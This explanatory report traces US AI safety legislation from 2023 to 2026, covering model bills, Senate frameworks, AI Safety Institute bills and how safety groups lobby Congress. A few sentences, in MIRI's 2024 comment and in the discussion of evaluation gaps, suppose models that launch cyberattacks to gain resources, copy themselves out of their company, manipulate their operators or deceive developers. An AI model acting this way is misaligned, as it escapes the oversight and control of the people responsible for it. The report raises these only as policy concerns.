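The drafters seem to have expected legal challenges. Most large bills have a severability clause, which keeps the rest of a law in force if a court strikes down one part. The clause in this bill also directed courts to amend an unconstitutional part so that it still reduced major security risks as far as the Constitution allowed. Matt Mittelsteadt, a technology policy researcher, took this to mean that AI was too frightening for constitutional limits to apply. Mowshowitz thought the clause was sensible because it made Congress's aim clear to judges. But rewriting statutes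 is usually Congress's job, and judges might well have declined to do it.

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, made the longest case against the bill in *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, published in Reason. He called the bill "shocking in its authoritarianism" and wrote that companies would need permission before developing software, with whatever conditions the agency chose to attach. He wrote that the bill would cover systems as harmless as weather forecasting and require open-source projects to verify and track their users. The administrator could shut down the whole frontier AI industry for six months without anyone else's approval. If the President declared an emergency, the administrator could also seize and destroy hardware and use guards to remove people from buildings.

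The group replied within weeks. Green-Lowe (2024), in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, disputed three of these points:

- Weather models were exempt, he wrote. That is roughly right, since they were on the fast-track list, though the fast track was a short form and not a complete exemption.
- He called the claim about open-source projects false, because they would pay no application fees and regulators would have to apply the safety rules to them fairly. This did not rebut Chilson, who had written about tracking users. The bill did make a plan for traceability one of the criteria for deployment.
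- Emergency powers would lapse after two months without the President's approval, not six. Green-Lowe had been responsible for writing the text, so his figure deserves some weight, but he was also defending it. Even two months is a long time for one official to be able to halt an industry.

His short letter did not address Chilson's other complaints. One was about a registry for high-performance AI chips, under which it would be a crime to buy, sell, give away or transport even one covered chip without the right form. Another was that the agency would be funded by its own fees and fines, which would give it a reason to impose more of them and leave Congress with less control over its budget.

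Chilson's best argument was that the bill created a "one-way ratchet", which made the agency's rules easy to tighten and hard to loosen. If the agency made a definition or scoring criterion stricter, a court could not weaken or set aside the change without clear and convincing evidence that doing so would pose no major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its authority. The Congressional Review Act lets Congress strike down an agency's rule and bars the agency from reissuing one that is substantially the same. Under the bill, a rule would count as different enough to reissue if the agency changed one important threshold or consequence by 20%.

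Under the bill, Congress could still have struck down the administrator's rules, and the administrator could have skipped the usual waiting period only when a major security risk made the delay dangerous. Chilson therefore overstated the exemption when he wrote that the bill tried to free the administrator from the Congressional Review Act. But the 20% provision would have let an agency bring back nearly the same rule repeatedly, and Mowshowitz agreed with Chilson that it should be removed.

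Mowshowitz worried most about the scoring. No applicant would have a right to a permit, however many criteria it met, because officials could mark it down for its reputation or for making them uncomfortable. He thought an administration could use this to punish somebody it disliked, such as Elon Musk, or to keep newcomers out. This is a more acute version of the capture problem from the 2023 hearings, since a new company has no reputation to score and OpenAI has plenty of resources. He wanted fewer points and more hard requirements written into the law.

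He also saw why the drafters had chosen discretion. A developer with good lawyers can comply with a fixed list of tests and still be reckless, and a list that guarded against such a developer would have to be much stricter for everyone. Robins supported the bill but agreed that it would work only if the agency's leaders believed in its purpose. If voters elected a President who appointed someone with no interest in AI safety, the bill's broad powers would do little good.

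Mowshowitz also objected that the appeals process would give developers several attempts to reverse a refusal. Courts give defendants several chances because they most want to avoid convicting an innocent person, but in this case, he argued, the worst error would be to approve a dangerous model. An acquaintance of his with political experience outside AI read the text and called it a very good first version. The acquaintance's main criticism was that an existing agency could have taken on the work more easily than a new one.

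Mowshowitz and Chilson read much of the text the same way and disagreed mostly about how dangerous future AI would be. Someone who expects a serious chance of catastrophe can accept a powerful agency that will sometimes be unfair. Chilson thought the Center for AI Policy was exaggerating the threat and saw only the drawbacks of such an agency.

### The 2025 edition

On 29 April 2025, when Donald Trump was president and Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress, the group released a second bill, the Responsible AI Act. Green-Lowe described the new text as "more Republican-friendly" because it relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy and administrative law. He was open about this political motive and did not argue that the new design would make AI safer than the old one.

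The biggest change was in who the law would cover. Developers who spent less than $1 billion on training would be exempt, as would makers of narrow systems (Center for AI Policy, 2025). The start-up with the $4 million model would no longer have to register it, test it monthly or apply for any permit. At the same $2 per chip-hour, $1 billion buys about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 700 times the 2024 threshold and seven times the FRONTIER Act's. Developers also pay for staff, data and experiments, so the real gap would depend on which costs the law counted, but it would be very large.

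The new floor answered most complaints about the effect on small companies. It also removed the early warning that monthly tests would have given if a cheap model turned out to be dangerous, and this loss would grow over time. If algorithms doubled in efficiency every year, as Amodei estimated in 2023, a developer could match a $1 billion model for about $250 million two years later, even without cheaper chips, and would not need a permit to release it.

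Above the threshold, a developer would hire independent auditors to confirm that it had adequate safeguards against catastrophe. A small federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would check whether the audit was accurate and complete. The office could demand more safeguards or refuse the permit the developer needed to deploy the model.

Green-Lowe argued that compulsory audits would give auditors more bargaining power. Some developers already paid outsiders to test their models, but they could restrict the testers' access or rush them, and often gave them a preliminary version instead of the one customers would use. The testers could do little about this, because no law required the company to have an audit. If a bad audit could stop a release, auditors would be in a much better position to insist on proper access and to report what they found.

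This would help only if the auditors wanted to be strict. When developers choose and pay their own auditors, a strict auditor may lose clients to a lenient one, as has happened in financial accounting. The group's safeguard was government review, so the office would need people who could spot a poor audit, and the bill gave it special powers to recruit them. The new version therefore shared the old one's weakness of depending entirely on the skill and motivation of a new federal body.

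Duffield's objection also still applied. Developers would deal with fewer officials but would still need the government's permission to release a model.

The largest data centres would have to meet minimum standards for physical security and cybersecurity, and check who their customers were. Wholesalers who sold at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter would have to report it, a much lighter duty than the registry that Chilson had described. Part of the purpose was to prepare for a pause in AI development. The group did not advocate a pause, but wanted the government to be able to order one. Green-Lowe wrote that the government had no list of the country's data centres, and that if it decided to halt some kinds of AI work, it would need months to hire experts and find out who owned the chips.

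The liability rules kept joint and several liability for catastrophic harm. Green-Lowe gave the example of a developer that hands the risky work to a business partner with little money. If the partner caused a disaster, victims could still recover everything from the developer. The federal government could sue on the public's behalf when a model created a major security risk. Private parties could sue under the bill only as a group, and only if an AI disaster had caused them at least $1 billion in tangible damage. These limits would rule out nearly every lawsuit over ordinary harm. That suited a bill about catastrophe, but it left a much narrower right to sue than the one Hawley had proposed in 2023.

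The emergency powers remained, with set procedures and a new provision to compensate innocent parties. Green-Lowe argued that a government with no plan might hesitate too long in a crisis, or overreact and nationalise all advanced AI. He conceded that some AI disasters could move too fast for any government to respond; the powers were meant for a crisis that took days or weeks.

He also responded to the fear that regulation would hand the lead to China. Much of China's progress came from copying American work, he argued, so better security at American data centres would slow China down more than careful audits would slow down the United States. The audits might delay a model by about three weeks. For America to lose the race because of this, China would have to be within three weeks of the United States, and an AI built recklessly would also have to end up sharing its makers' values. He considered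 this combination very unlikely. His argument is convincing for a three-week delay, but it would be much weaker if the office refused permits for months, which the bill gave it the power to do.

### No sponsor, and other outside drafts

No member of Congress introduced either edition. Chilson noted in mid-2024 that the first had no sponsor. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) offered the second as a template and named no member who had taken it up. The group admitted that the bill was "relatively ambitious" for Congress at the time but considered its contents close to the minimum needed to protect humanity. It was willing to let offices use a small part of the text, write a compromise or leave the group's name off. Some of the language could therefore have reached Congress without credit, which would be hard to trace. The group has since largely stopped work for lack of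 money.

Green-Lowe gave different accounts of how much the lack of a sponsor mattered. In his 2024 letter he said it was crucial that Congress pass the first edition quickly. A year later he wrote that the group did not aim to get its bill passed in any particular year, and wanted its ideas to be familiar and well understood when Congress was ready to act. The second goal is more realistic but much harder to fail at. He could fairly point out that neither Congress nor any other organisation had yet written an equally comprehensive AI safety bill.

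Few outsiders have written full legal text since then. The main exception is the policy writer Dean Ball, whose draft took nearly the opposite approach. Ball (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, rejected licensing and argued that courts could govern a fast-changing technology better through ordinary negligence lawsuits. His draft would require any developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the past 36 months to publish a safety framework. Developers would have to state which dangerous capabilities they tested for and what results would make them stop training or deployment, but they would choose those limits themselves. The Federal Trade Commission could penalise developers that did not comply. For three years, states could not impose new duties on how developers build or release models in the areas of pricing algorithms,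 discrimination, disclosure and mental health.

Safety groups have mostly published outlines. In a brief for American lawmakers, ControlAI proposed creating a regulator with three kinds of licence for models above certain compute thresholds, and banning capabilities such as unauthorised self-replication and autonomous self-improvement. ControlAI's proposal is closer to the 2024 model bill than to the 2025 one. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) would let accredited private verifiers add to government examinations, but only the government could impose binding consequences. Covered developers would also report confidentially every quarter on how far they had automated their own AI research, and would report any material change within four business days.

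The 2025 model bill and the July 2026 FRONTIER Act both rely on private auditors, but the auditors' findings have different consequences. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor that believes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The developer can keep operating the model unless the Secretary then issues an emergency order. Under the Center for AI Policy's bill, the developer could not release the model until the federal office was satisfied with the audit.

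## 2024: from Senate frameworks to the first catastrophic-risk bill

In April 2024, the month the Center for AI Policy launched its first model bill, four senators published the first framework in Congress to deal only with extreme risks from AI. They were Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and Angus King of Maine, an independent who caucused with the Democrats. By December they had turned the framework into a bill. Other AI bills got further that year, but they required much less of developers.

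### The April framework

The senators addressed their framework to Schumer and the three colleagues who had hosted the AI Insight Forums with him. They relied heavily on warnings from inside the government in their letter, which King's office published in *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024). One warning came from Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, who had told a Senate committee that a small group working in secret with powerful enough AI could develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. The senators conceded that a dedicated person could already find much of the relevant information online, but they worried about a single tool that put it together for people with no expertise.

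The two-page framework, which AGORA reproduces as *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), addresses biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. It would have applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that were either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The senators took the compute threshold from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. At $2 an hour per H100 chip, a training run of that size would cost about $140 million in chip rental, so the framework would have exempted nearly all start-ups.

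The duties followed the life of a model:

- Companies that sold or rented out large amounts of computing hardware for AI would report big purchases and vet their customers, especially foreign ones.
- Developers would notify the government before they started a training run. They would build in safeguards against the four risks and protect the model from theft and leaks.
- Before release, developers would put the model through an evaluation and obtain a licence.

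The licence would come in tiers. A low-risk model could qualify for open-source release, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers. Developers would need the licence to release a model but not to train it, which settled a point that Blumenthal and Hawley had left open in September 2023.

The senators offered four options for who should run the system: a new body to coordinate existing agencies, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, or a new agency. They modelled the coordinating body on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for security risks. The Energy Department had experience with supercomputers and nuclear secrets. Whichever body Congress chose, the senators wanted weapons and security specialists to work there alongside AI scientists.

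The senators asked for comments by 17 May. MIRI replied that day in *Re: Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), calling the framework "an excellent first step". Its main criticism was that the senators had considered only people who misuse AI, when a model might also cause a disaster through its own behaviour, even with a careful and well-meaning user. MIRI's examples were a model that launches a cyberattack to get more resources, copies itself out of the company, or manipulates the people running it. Because these things could happen before release, MIRI wanted developers to test for them during training too.

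MIRI also wanted outside audits and a compute threshold that the regulator could lower on its own. MIRI cited research finding that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves about every eight months, a faster pace than Amodei had estimated in 2023.

### The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act

On 19 December 2024 the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. They chose the Commerce Department to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, led by a Senate-confirmed under secretary with national security experience. The office could hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil-service rules, and at least eight other agencies would lend it staff. The bill authorised $50 million for the office.

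The bill kept the earlier compute threshold, covering only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A model also had to be accessible to users in the United States, and either general-purpose or designed for work on biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. The bill added radiological threats to the original four risks. At least every two years, the Secretary of Commerce would send Congress any recommended changes to the definition, but changing it would still require a new law.

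Data centres had their own threshold, a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second. A centre of that size running at full speed would reach the model threshold in under 12 days. Its owner would have to report its location and ownership. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud providers would have to record foreign customers' names, their ultimate owners and where they would use the chips or services, and flag transactions that could threaten national security.

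Developers would report on how they were following two sets of standards, one for cybersecurity and one for reducing the five risks during development. The second set would cover measures such as red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model produce something dangerous, and the choice of training data. Unlike the framework, the bill did not require developers to notify the government before a training run.

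Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* described the required pre-release evaluation as a "take-home test". The office would design the evaluation, and the developer would run it on its own model and send in the results with written notice that it planned to deploy. Officials would judge the results against a standard rubric, looking for an increase over "baseline risk", meaning what a person could do without a covered frontier model. This baseline would rise as smaller models below the threshold improved, so the same dangerous ability would gradually count for less.

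The office would then have 90 days to review the model and could demand more material from the developer. If it found "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security from any of the five threats, it could prohibit deployment. It would have to explain its decision, and the developer could ask for a second review, also limited to 90 days, or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years, and breaking other parts of the law could cost up to $1 million a day.

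This was much weaker than the licence in the April framework. A developer would no longer need the government's permission, and the office would not have to review every model. The sponsors advertised a "presumption of approval". The bill does not use that phrase, but the effect is similar, since a developer could go ahead unless the office stopped it. The text did not expressly require developers to wait the full 90 days, although the department could have closed this gap by regulation. The gap would matter most for open weights, which a developer cannot take back once released.

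The office's power to block also applied only to deployment, which the bill defined as giving someone outside the company access to the model. A developer could use a dangerous model internally without a review or time limit.

### Praise for the bill, and the missing half of the problem

Safety groups welcomed the bill. In *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), the Center for AI Policy called it the first federal bill to require robust oversight of frontier AI, and said it would greatly improve security with little or no harm to innovation. The group liked the bill's deadline for reviews and its threat of prison. It admitted that the bill had come too late to pass, but hoped the next Congress would use it as a blueprint.

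A few months later Green-Lowe, who had made that statement as the group's director, wrote that the bill dealt with misuse involving weapons of mass destruction but not with AI that was misaligned with human values or that upset the global balance of power. He was asking donors for money at the time and comparing the bill with his own group's more ambitious text, so he had a reason to emphasize its gaps. But he was right about its scope, because the bill barred the office from requiring its evaluation to test for anything except chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks.

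Americans for Responsible Innovation read the bill differently. MacKenzie's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks* described it as a safeguard against both "misuse and misalignment". This is partly right. A test of whether a model can break into computers measures a dangerous ability, whether a person or the model itself decides to use it, so the office might have stopped some models that would have been dangerous even without a malicious user. But the developer could satisfy the office by showing that the model had enough safeguards against producing dangerous outputs. A model that reliably refused to help terrorists could pass without anyone checking whether it deceived its developer or would try to copy itself.

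The senators kept the bill's scope narrow, probably for political reasons, even though MIRI had raised this objection seven months before they introduced it. Weapons and hackers are familiar national security problems, and the sponsors presented the whole bill as a way to keep America ahead of its adversaries. The bill would still have made the office study "unforeseen challenges and new risks" every two years, which could have brought the risk of losing control of AI back to Congress's attention.

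Green-Lowe's praise and criticism are compatible. A group that wants a regulator for misaligned AI can reasonably support one for bioweapons first, since Congress would find it easier to expand an existing office's responsibilities than to create a new office. But Congress had no time to do either, because its term ended two weeks after the senators introduced the bill. Romney, who had not sought re-election, then left the Senate.

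### Schumer's roadmap

Schumer's Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published its own plan on 15 May 2024, two days before the deadline for comments on the Romney framework. The group had spent a year on briefings and forums with more than 150 experts. Its 31-page roadmap contained no bill text and left the Senate's committees to write the laws. Fechner, Shapanka and Klein (2024) noted in *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released* that the roadmap did not even contemplate a comprehensive AI law.

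The senators' most concrete request was for the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defence, as soon as possible. Their priorities included funding for the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had recently set up inside NIST.

The roadmap's chapter on safeguards was less than two pages long. It encouraged companies to test their systems and not to release any that fell short of industry standards. It also encouraged committees to consider rules based on what a system can do, and to work out "what circumstances would warrant a requirement of pre-deployment evaluation". Romney's group had proposed an answer a month earlier. In the chapter on national security, the roadmap asked committees to define AGI better, estimate how likely it was and how dangerous it would be, and then develop a policy.

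Safety groups were divided over the roadmap. The Center for AI Policy was the harshest critic, writing in *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024) that "the roadmap has no destination". It complained that after a year of listening, Senate leaders were still asking Congress to analyse the risks and had no draft law.

Tegmark (2024) was friendlier in *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*, applauding the senators for recognising the risks from AGI and asking for more action soon. In later recommendations, the Future of Life Institute worried that leaving the work to committees could delay legislation until it was too late to help, and asked again for audits and licences for the most advanced systems.

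Americans for Responsible Innovation was the most pleased with the Senate AI roadmap. In the group's statement, Gastfriend (2024) called it an impressive achievement. The senators were willing to support funding that the group had requested. In April, it and the Center for AI Safety had been among more than 80 organisations that signed a letter urging Congress to fund NIST's AI work in full (Federation of American Scientists, 2024).

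Miller and Hendrix (2024) found in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* that most of civil society outside the safety groups disliked the roadmap. Civil rights organisations objected mainly that it offered little on discrimination. The directors of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, called the forums a "stalling tactic" that had diverted the momentum for regulation into a closed process dominated by companies. IBM's chief executive, however, praised the roadmap.

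### The Thune–Klobuchar bill

Two kinds of AI safety bill got through committee in 2024. The Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, which Republican John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar had introduced in November 2023, would have placed more duties on companies than the other kind. Four senators from each party, including Thune and Klobuchar, eventually backed it, according to the official bill record.

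Thune and Klobuchar proposed regulating AI by its use, much as IBM had recommended to the Senate in 2023. *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee* (2024) summarises the version the committee approved, which sorted systems into "high-impact" and "critical-impact" ones. Companies deploying high-impact systems would send transparency reports to the Commerce Department. Those deploying critical-impact systems would carry out detailed risk assessments and certify that they met the department's testing standards.

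The companies would do the certifying themselves. Before the department could set any standards, it would have to give Congress a five-year plan for testing and certification, and consult an advisory committee of industry representatives. The department could also exempt companies that applied for an exemption. A company that discovered it was breaking a standard would have to tell the department at once and propose a remedy, and the department could order further remedies.

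The bill had the same weakness as IBM's approach, in that a laboratory could train a very dangerous model without triggering most of these duties. One provision came close to the safety groups' concerns, under which NIST would support standard methods for detecting unexpected properties in AI systems. The Center for AI Policy endorsed the bill despite its weakness. Thune became majority leader in January 2025, and senators used the bill as a basis for talks on frontier AI in 2026.

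### The attempt to put the AI Safety Institute into law

The other bills would have given the AI Safety Institute a basis in statute, so that a president could no longer close it or change its purpose without asking Congress. Democrat Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, and Republican Todd Young introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in April 2024. Under the bill, the institute would develop voluntary standards but could not force developers to do anything. The government would also set up facilities with the national laboratories to test AI models.

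That helps explain why the industry supported it. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the bill in the week of the committee vote, according to the newsletter Transformer. In October, the technology trade association ITI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) organised a letter asking congressional leaders to complete the legislation that year (ITI and ARI, 2024). Its 66 signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Lockheed Martin and Palantir, as well as the Center for AI Policy, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice. They argued that the United States would otherwise let other countries write the rules. The letter shows agreement on a research body but little else, since companies that signed it may still oppose mandatory testing.

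The safety groups saw these bills as a first step. The Center for AI Policy endorsed the House version in *CAIP Welcomes Useful AI Bills From House SS&T Committee* (2024), arguing that better ways to measure AI safety would remove a common objection to mandatory audits. The group wanted Congress to pass the bills quickly so that lawmakers could move on to "more ambitious AI policies" in 2025.

The Senate Commerce Committee pulled the bill from a markup in May. On 31 July, it approved both that bill and the Thune–Klobuchar bill by voice vote, according to its record of the *Executive Session* (2024). The same day, it approved the VET AI Act, under which NIST would write guidelines for outside evaluators of AI systems.

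Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, was the main opponent. He mocked AI companies for claiming to need the government to save them from their own products, and said the existential dangers were "all theoretical". He proposed amendments to remove the institute from the bill and to bar the president from regulating AI without an act of Congress. The committee rejected both, according to DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024). It accepted another of his amendments, which told the president to stop federal agencies from issuing rules that AI should be "designed in an equitable way". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist, complained that the change would destroy the bill and gut Biden's executive order (IT Brew, 2024).

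In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu introduced the AI Advancement and Reliability Act on 9 September, and the Science Committee approved it by voice vote two days later. The committee's page for *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists endorsements from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, the Center for AI Policy and Americans for Responsible Innovation, among others.

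Two Democrats on the committee, Haley Stevens and Zoe Lofgren, were less happy with the details, according to DLA Piper's *AI legislation advances in US House of Representatives* (2024). Both thought the $10 million the bill authorised was far too little, and Stevens pointed out that Britain and Canada were spending much more. The bill also renamed the institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, dropping the word "safety", which Lofgren, a co-sponsor, feared would cause confusion abroad. The chairman, Frank Lucas, replied that the sum matched what the institute already had and that he did not want to hand over a blank cheque.

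The two chambers therefore still had to agree on a name and a budget. The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) also pointed out a smaller problem. The Senate bill told "the Director" to establish the institute without specifying which director, while another part of the bill used that word for the head of the National Science Foundation.

Schumer, who controlled the Senate's schedule, had co-sponsored the Future of AI Innovation Act. But the committee did not formally send it to the full Senate until 18 December, 140 days after the committee vote, according to the official record of the bill. It sent the Thune–Klobuchar bill the same day. With two weeks left in that Congress, either bill would in practice have needed unanimous consent, which Cruz could refuse, or a place in a must-pass bill. Lawyers at Mintz, in *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills*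 (2024), had expected Schumer to try the second route, but Congress passed its year-end defence and spending bills without establishing the institute in law.

The House bill never reached the floor either. The Lobby's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024), a page on a bill-tracking site, lists the September committee vote as the bill's last action. All of these bills expired on 3 January 2025, when the new Congress began.

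## How safety groups lobby: meetings, briefings and edits to bills

Safety groups do much of their lobbying in short meetings with congressional staff. Most members of Congress have little time to study AI, so they rely on their staff to read proposals, meet the people behind them and recommend which ones to support. Akash Wasil, then working with the Center for AI Safety, held 50 to 70 of these meetings in May and June 2023. He later described them in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, an online conversation he published with hath.

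### Who works in a congressional office

The chief of staff runs the office and is usually the member's closest adviser. The legislative director supervises the work on bills, and each legislative assistant covers several policy areas. Legislative correspondents mostly answer letters from constituents. Interns and fellows normally have the least influence, but some members trust one as their expert on a subject. Wasil mostly met legislative assistants and correspondents, but also met a few legislative directors.

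All of them are short of time. Wasil reckoned that AI competed with about a hundred other priorities. The Center for AI Policy later estimated that a typical staffer with several policy areas could spend 20 to 30 minutes a year thinking about AI.

Committees have their own staff, including counsels, who are lawyers working for the chair or the minority party's senior member. They help write and negotiate the committee's bills. One reader of Akash and hath's conversation, who had tried to work on AI policy in Washington in 2018, was astonished that Wasil had not mentioned committees. This reader warned that the least powerful members are the easiest to talk to, and that their staff are skilled at making visitors feel heard.

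Wasil agreed that committees were extremely important to anyone promoting a bill. He wrote that a group ideally needs a chair who likes the bill and at least one committee member who will keep asking colleagues to discuss it. It can be hard to predict which committee will handle an AI bill, because Congress has no AI committee.

### One staff meeting

Wasil got his meetings by sending a mass email to technology staffers. It briefly described the Center for AI Safety and a comment he was preparing for the Commerce Department on holding AI developers accountable. He had little policy experience. He had consulted 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance beforehand, but most had never talked to congressional staff, and one prominent person told him not to go. Many staffers still replied, though he doubted he could have got as many meetings on any other subject.

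Wasil met staffers in the member's office or on Zoom. He would ask if the staffer had any questions about AI, but usually the staffer wanted him to start. He introduced himself, said he was working on global security risks from advanced AI, and outlined his ideas for regulation, including licensing. Then he stopped for questions. Some staffers wanted to hear more about extinction. Others asked what a large language model was, what to do about deepfakes, or how Congress could regulate AI without losing to China.

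Many of them asked whether he had draft legislation. He didn't, and he later wished he had, because staff seemed to take people more seriously if they brought bill text. He later helped the Center for AI Policy draft a bill. Halfway through the trip, he started bringing a one-page summary because his comment for the Commerce Department ran to more than 20 pages.

About one in ten offices was considering introducing an AI bill or playing a large part in someone else's. Staff in other offices were often worried about extinction too, but had no plans to work on it and were glad somebody else was. Wasil sent everyone his finished comment and wrote personally to those who had shown the most interest. A few staffers sent him work their offices were drafting or introduced him to colleagues, and he met two members of Congress this way.

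He thought most of the trip's value lay in finding allies. About four staffers, three Democrats and one Republican, cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help with a bill. That was roughly one for every 15 meetings. He was wary of reading much into the general friendliness, because staff are supposed to be kind to visitors and nobody was going to tell him he had wasted their time.

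### The Center for AI Policy's 406 meetings

The Center for AI Policy made these visits routine. Green-Lowe counted 406 congressional meetings in a little under two years, when the group averaged about six full-time staff. He wrote that they saw most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate for half an hour about once a quarter. With 406 meetings, the group could have seen about 50 people a quarter, or somewhat more in the second year, when most of the meetings took place. He therefore can't have meant the offices of all 535 voting members.

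The group held eight briefings on Capitol Hill to meet new staffers, and reached more than 150. Each was a panel of experts with differing views on AI and a subject staff already followed, such as education or cybersecurity. The group also invited staffers and AI researchers to happy hours.

Green-Lowe published these numbers in his appeal to donors, so he had good reason to present them favourably. He admitted that even the most unwelcome group can often get a meeting or two with a junior staffer, since an office would rather humour it than offend it. But he said that legislative directors and committee counsel met his group repeatedly and asked it for advice.

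Three offices accepted the group's edits to bills they were proposing. The edits would, for example, give a safety office more power, keep safety officials financially independent, and assign new powers to an agency that could use them well. This is better evidence of influence than meetings, because the offices changed what they were going to ask Congress to pass. But it is impossible to check, because Green-Lowe would not name the offices and said only that the members were fairly senior. Naming them would have been a serious breach of Washington's norms. None of the edited bills passed, which he blamed on an unusually unproductive Congress.

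In 2025 several offices invited the group to suggest AI safety measures for the 2026 defence and spending bills. It submitted fifteen, but ran out of money before Congress finished those bills.

### Why offices want endorsements

One of the most common questions staffers asked the Center for AI Policy was what some other group thought of its policy. Green-Lowe explained that most offices only want to support a bill with a good chance of passing, which depends partly on who supports and opposes it. A sponsor's staff can use a list of endorsements to answer that question when they look for co-sponsors, and can quote the endorsers in the press release. The Center endorsed about a dozen bills. Three sponsors quoted it in their announcements, and the House Science Committee linked to its endorsements of several bills.

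The 2024 Nucleic Acid Screening Act would have provided $5 million to develop ways for companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers' identities. The fear was that terrorists could use AI to design a biological weapon, order the sequence from one of these companies and have it posted to a throwaway address. The Center for AI Policy was the only organisation listed as an endorser, and Green-Lowe thought the bill deserved much more support.

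Green-Lowe called this "pretty insane", since the bill was cheap and fairly uncontroversial. He argued that when no advocates endorse such a bill, members conclude that experts do not see the risk as important, so the members save their political capital for something else. The bill expired with that Congress.

Some research has found that bills with more endorsements tend to attract more co-sponsors. This fits Green-Lowe's account, but a popular bill would probably attract more of both anyway. Endorsements also aren't enough to pass a bill. The 2024 House bill on the AI Safety Institute had plenty of them but never reached the floor.

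The group also endorsed two congressional candidates who had pledged to promote AI safety. One of them, the New Jersey Republican Tom Kean Jr., later wrote to the heads of AI companies to press them on their voluntary security commitments. According to Green-Lowe, the letter echoed some wording from the group's candidate questionnaire. If so, the group had some influence on what a member of Congress asked the companies, though the letter was not binding.

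### ControlAI and the request for a ban

The Center for AI Policy chose not to ask for a ban or a pause on superintelligence research. Green-Lowe wrote that when its staff raised the idea, they tended to get blank stares and the meeting soon ended, but congressional staffers listened with respect to talk of mandatory audits and invited them back to meet more senior people. He thought a global moratorium would probably protect humanity better if governments could enact and enforce it, but he saw no way for his group to bring one about.

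ControlAI asks for the ban anyway. Its representatives tell lawmakers that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The group says it doesn't support measures that leave this risk in place, such as a moratorium on data centres.

In five months, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and more than 90 congressional offices. It had one American staff member for most of that time, and a second joined in the last month. Andrea (2026), writing for the group in March 2026, gave the same figure for offices. ControlAI says on a later page about its American work that it has briefed more than 100 members and staff since mid-2025. This may be hardly any increase, since 18 members and 90 offices already add up to 108 if none overlap.

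The group's best-known results are in the United Kingdom. More than 110 lawmakers there, about half of those it has briefed, support its campaign, and the House of Lords has held two debates on superintelligence, as Andrea reported. Supporting the British campaign means recognising superintelligence as a national security threat, which is easier than voting for a ban. The group's totals for Congress count the people and offices it has briefed, whether or not they agree with it.

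ControlAI's access is consistent with Green-Lowe's claim that asking for a ban ended meetings quickly, since a short meeting still counts as a briefing. But he was describing 2023 to early 2025, and staffers may be more willing to discuss a ban now that they have seen much more capable models. Wasil's experience gives some support to ControlAI's bluntness. In 2023 he mentioned loss of control and superintelligence only as part of a longer list of dangers, and he later wrote that he would emphasise them more if he did it again. Several staffers had told him they were already worried about something similar.

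The two groups also needed different things from a meeting. A staffer can act on a request for audits by editing a bill the office is already writing. ControlAI wants lawmakers to understand the danger first, and expects laws and treaties to follow once enough of them do. Its approach could succeed even if no office changes a bill for years, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it is working.

Nearly all these figures come from the groups themselves, which count different things. The Center for AI Policy's 406 meetings include many visits to the same people, whereas ControlAI counts members and offices. The figures do show that the groups gained access. Before 2023, many people who worked on AI risk feared they would look crazy if they talked to policymakers about extinction, but hundreds of offices and staffers have since agreed to listen. The figures can't show whether the meetings changed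 anyone's vote. There have been few relevant votes, and the committees that approved the main AI bills of 2024 did so by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted.

### Students and letter-writers

Congressional offices pay more attention to people from their own state or district, so safety groups also recruit volunteers. In February 2025 the Center for AI Policy brought teams from 14 universities to Capitol Hill, where they gave staffers interactive demonstrations of AI risks. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, toured the exhibits for half an hour. Green-Lowe thought that a single student group could seem idealistic and perhaps naive, but that offices would find it harder to dismiss 20 groups working together.

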